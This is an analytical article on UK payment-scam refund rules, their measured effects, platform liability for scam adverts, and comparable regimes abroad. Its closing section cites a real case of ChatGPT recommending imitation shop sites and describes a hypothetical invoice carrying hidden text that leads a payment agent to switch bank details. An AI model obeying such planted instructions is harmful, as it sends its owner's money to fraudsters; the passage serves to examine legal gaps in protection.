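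Refunds, including any for the boot buyer's £40, still depend heavily on where a person banks. Before October 2024 most large banks followed a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses in 2023, and other firms refunded 17 per cent. Under the compulsory rules, refunds ranged from 48 to 94 per cent of losses at firms that had followed the code, and from 21 to 45 per cent at the others. Some of that gap comes from differences in how firms record claims and how many of their customers' losses fall outside the rules. But the firms outside the code also deducted an excess in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for code members. The share of claimants whom firms classed as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 per cent.

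In a survey for the regulator in January 2025, about half of victims had sought their money back, and only 24 per cent of people knew about the refund rules. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, an article about the regulator's research, reports that the most common cases were purchase scams of less than £200. If the bank deducts the full excess, a victim of such a scam gets back less than half of the loss.

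### Did the rules reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics collected data from firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments and sorted scams by the date they happened. The monthly value of losses was about 21 per cent lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Frontier left out January to September 2024, when banks were already preparing for the change. It counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, because the latest months would otherwise have looked better than they were. It also adjusted for the yearly summer peak in fraud.

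Small frauds followed a different trend. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of lower-value scams in which people paid for goods or paid fees in advance. There is some evidence that fraudsters were asking for several small payments instead of one large one. The refund rules might be expected to produce this pattern, because banks have less to gain from stopping small frauds. Cheap chatbots could also produce it, and the payment data can't be used to separate the two causes.

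It is hard to tell how much of the overall fall came from the rules, because they applied to every bank on the same day and left no unaffected group for comparison. The evaluators instead looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most. This pattern is consistent with the rules having worked, since the worst firms stood to pay the most. But a firm with an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year, whatever the rules are. Bank staff also told the evaluators that the rules had prompted or sped up much of their work on fraud, though some of it was already planned. The rules probably reduced losses, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

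Seers, a Reuters journalist, reports that by the banks' own figures, however, losses to this type of fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, counts a claim when a bank closes it, and its figures include businesses and international payments. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many of the losses in the 2025 figures probably predate the rules. When Frontier Economics left out investment fraud and used the claim dates, its results broadly matched UK Finance's.

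This explanation is weaker for 2026. UK Finance counted 138,345 cases in the first half of the year, 25 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69 per cent were purchase scams, with an average loss of roughly £690. Buyers usually know within weeks if their goods haven't arrived, so late reporting probably accounts for little of the growth in such cases. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' services, also found more frequent, lower-value fraud in early 2026, with an average loss of £676.

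These figures are the best evidence in bank data that small frauds are increasing, but they measure claims, and victims may have become more willing to claim. The Crime Survey's estimate for fraud other than bank and card fraud hardly changed between early 2025 and mid-2026. The regulator's narrower count was also fairly steady, with 58,400 accepted claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6 per cent fewer than in the previous summer.

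Frontier Economics put the cost of the rules to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in losses gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The evaluators consider this cautious because they think online payments and AI would have increased fraud without the rules. That is plausible, but they could not measure it, and their estimate shouldn't count as evidence that AI was increasing fraud.

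### Careless customers, blocked payments and uncovered channels

Banks had warned that people who expect a refund would stop taking care. The regulator sees no sign of this, because banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution. That figure is a poor measure of how careful people are, as bank staff told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. Stronger evidence is that three in four people didn't know about the rules, so the prospect of a refund under them couldn't have made those people less careful. People could still become less careful as awareness grows. This is unlikely to matter for a £40 payment at a bank that deducts the full excess, because the customer bears the whole loss.

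False claims also seem uncommon. Banks rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because they had evidence that the customer was lying, though some banks suspect more false claims than they can prove.

The effect on legitimate payments is less clear. Banks have added warnings and now hold some payments for checks, mostly those they consider risky, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. People still use Faster Payments more each year, but the evaluation doesn't include a count of the legitimate payments that banks delayed or refused. The regulator had forecast that delays and extra steps would cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year, but Frontier Economics didn't estimate this cost. A cost at the top of that range would cancel most or all of the net benefit.

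Fraud has also grown where the rules don't apply. Losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, and if unreported frauds fell as much as reported ones, the rules' net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that rise began in the spring of 2023, well before the rules. An operator of fake shops could avoid the British refund rules by asking customers to pay into a foreign account.

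Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere, and UK Finance's figures support this complaint. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of its cases started on online platforms and another 16 per cent on phone networks. An industry critic quoted by Payment Expert (2026) called the system "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system", but the fall in losses suggests that this is too harsh.

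### What scam advertising was worth to Meta

A November 2025 Reuters article by Jeff Horwitz reported that Meta banned advertisers only when it was 95 per cent certain they were committing fraud. According to the article, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones that showed clear signs of fraud, and that these alone earned about $7 billion a year.

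Meta also set an enforcement threshold based on its own losses rather than its users'. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. That may be a real improvement, but Meta has a record of ignoring valid reports, so the number of reports is an uncertain measure of scam advertising.

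According to Reuters, Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while scam advertisements with a higher legal risk earned the company $3.5 billion every six months. On those figures, risking the fine was cheaper than giving up the advertisements, so Becker's reasoning about offenders applies to a company in this position.

### Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, platforms must assess the risk that users will meet fraud on their services, take steps to reduce it, and remove fraudulent content once they know about it. These duties began in March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Meta, 10 per cent would be far more than the $1 billion in fines its staff expected. Ofcom's early fines under the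 Act were for matters other than fraud, such as the message board 4chan's refusal to answer its requests for information.

The Act also provides for a duty on the largest services to keep out fraudulent paid advertisements, but this duty depends on further work by Ofcom. In June 2026 UK Finance was still urging Ofcom to move faster on tougher fraud duties. By November it was also asking for identity checks on marketplace sellers and for financial contributions from technology and phone companies. Its members would save money if platforms paid more, though the proposals could still be right.

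The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content that people report, but not to search for it generally. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks such as fraud. Online marketplaces have to collect a trader's name, address and payment details before letting them sell to consumers. This check suits small frauds well because it happens before anyone has paid and costs the same however little each buyer might lose. But it doesn't cover a fake shop with its own website, and a seller could pass it with a stolen identity.

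The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the Act. It imposed its first such fine, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. X had sold blue ticks that made accounts look verified without properly checking who held them, and its public archive of advertisements was inadequate. Both failings help impersonators, but the Commission did not fine X for carrying scams, and the fine does not show whether fraud has fallen.

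Publishing data on banks and platforms may do less than regulators hope. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to publish a report in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting such data every year. The regulator has published comparisons of banks since October 2023. Frontier Economics found that bank staff used them as a benchmark, but found no clear evidence that customers had left the banks with poor results. Few people are likely to leave a social network because of poor results either, though the report could help Ofcom decide which platforms to look at first.

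### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, makes refunds depend on fault. It covers phishing in which a fraudster poses as a genuine organisation, obtains the victim's login details and takes the money. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending an alert about a payment, the bank pays. If only the phone company failed in its duties, for example by letting through a fake sender's name, the phone company pays. If neither failed, the victim bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover people who sent the money themselves, so neither the boot buyer nor the man who paid for the train fare would get anything. Singapore's police publish figures on scams, but the totals include many kinds that the framework doesn't cover, so its effect can't be isolated from them.

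Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers more kinds of business. It requires companies in industries that the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government intended to start with banks, phone companies and some online platforms. Victims can seek compensation if a company broke its duties, but refunds are not automatic. Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* argues that many victims still bear the cost of failures by banks and regulators. A dispute over whether a company took reasonable steps would hardly be worth the time for someone who lost £40. The framework could still help if its fines led companies to block more scams, but it is too new for a before-and-after comparison.

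The EU's new payment rules come closest to making platforms pay. Under the agreement that negotiators for the Parliament and member states reached in November 2025, a bank must refund a customer if the fraudster posed as that bank. The bank can then recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Advertisers of financial services must also prove to the largest platforms that they are authorised to offer them. The rules will apply only after a transition period, so there are no results yet. The refund rule would do little for customers of a fake boot shop, because the shop doesn't pose as a bank. They would have to rely on the banks' other duties to prevent fraud.

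The Payments Association (2026), a trade body, cites official European figures of €2.5 billion for fraudulent bank transfers. In Ireland, scams in which victims sent the money themselves made up more than 45 per cent of payment fraud by value, up from 35 per cent in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. More than 10 per cent of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, compared with 3.9 per cent in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Irish losses rose while Frontier Economics found a fall in Britain, but the two sets of figures count different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

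| Rules | When a company must pay or act | A £40 payment to a fake shop | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| British refunds | A fraudster tricked the customer into a domestic transfer | Covered, but the excess may take it all | First-year evaluation and regular data |
| Singapore's framework | A bank or phone company failed in a duty in a phishing case | Not covered | Nothing that isolates its effect |
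| Australia's framework | A company didn't take reasonable steps | Compensation possible, but only after a dispute | Too new |
| EU payment rules | The fraudster posed as the bank, or a platform left up fraud it knew about | Unlikely to lead to a refund | Not yet in use |
| Online Safety Act and Digital Services Act | The platform failed to manage risks or deal with illegal content | No refund | Some fines, but no measured effect on fraud |

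These duties have a great advantage over police work for small frauds because they don't require anyone to identify the offender or prove that AI was involved. Only the British rules let people who were tricked into paying get a refund without showing that a company was at fault.

### When the customer's AI is deceived

The British rules may fit less well when the victim is the one using the AI. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova's commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, describes a real case similar to the invented boot shops. The shoe company Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed. Fraudsters then built imitations of the site to target its former customers. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that ChatGPT was recommending some of the imitations to people who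 asked it for shopping help.

A person who follows such a recommendation and pays by bank transfer has an ordinary claim, because a fraudster has still deceived them. The outcome is less clear when the payment is made by an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks such as purchases by itself. Abbasova imagines a small business that lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use different bank details, and the agent does so.

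If a fraudster tricks an AI agent into making a payment, British law might not entitle the agent's owner to a refund. Banks normally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but the bank could argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The refund rules for authorised payments apply when someone manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software.

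The regulator's published plan for its December 2026 consultation covers civil disputes, customer caution and slow claims, but not AI agents. The regulator expects to announce its decisions in May 2027, and any changes would take effect within six months. If agents are making many small purchases by then, a fraudster could build thirty fake shops aimed at them, and the unanswered question about refunds would affect a great many £40 payments.
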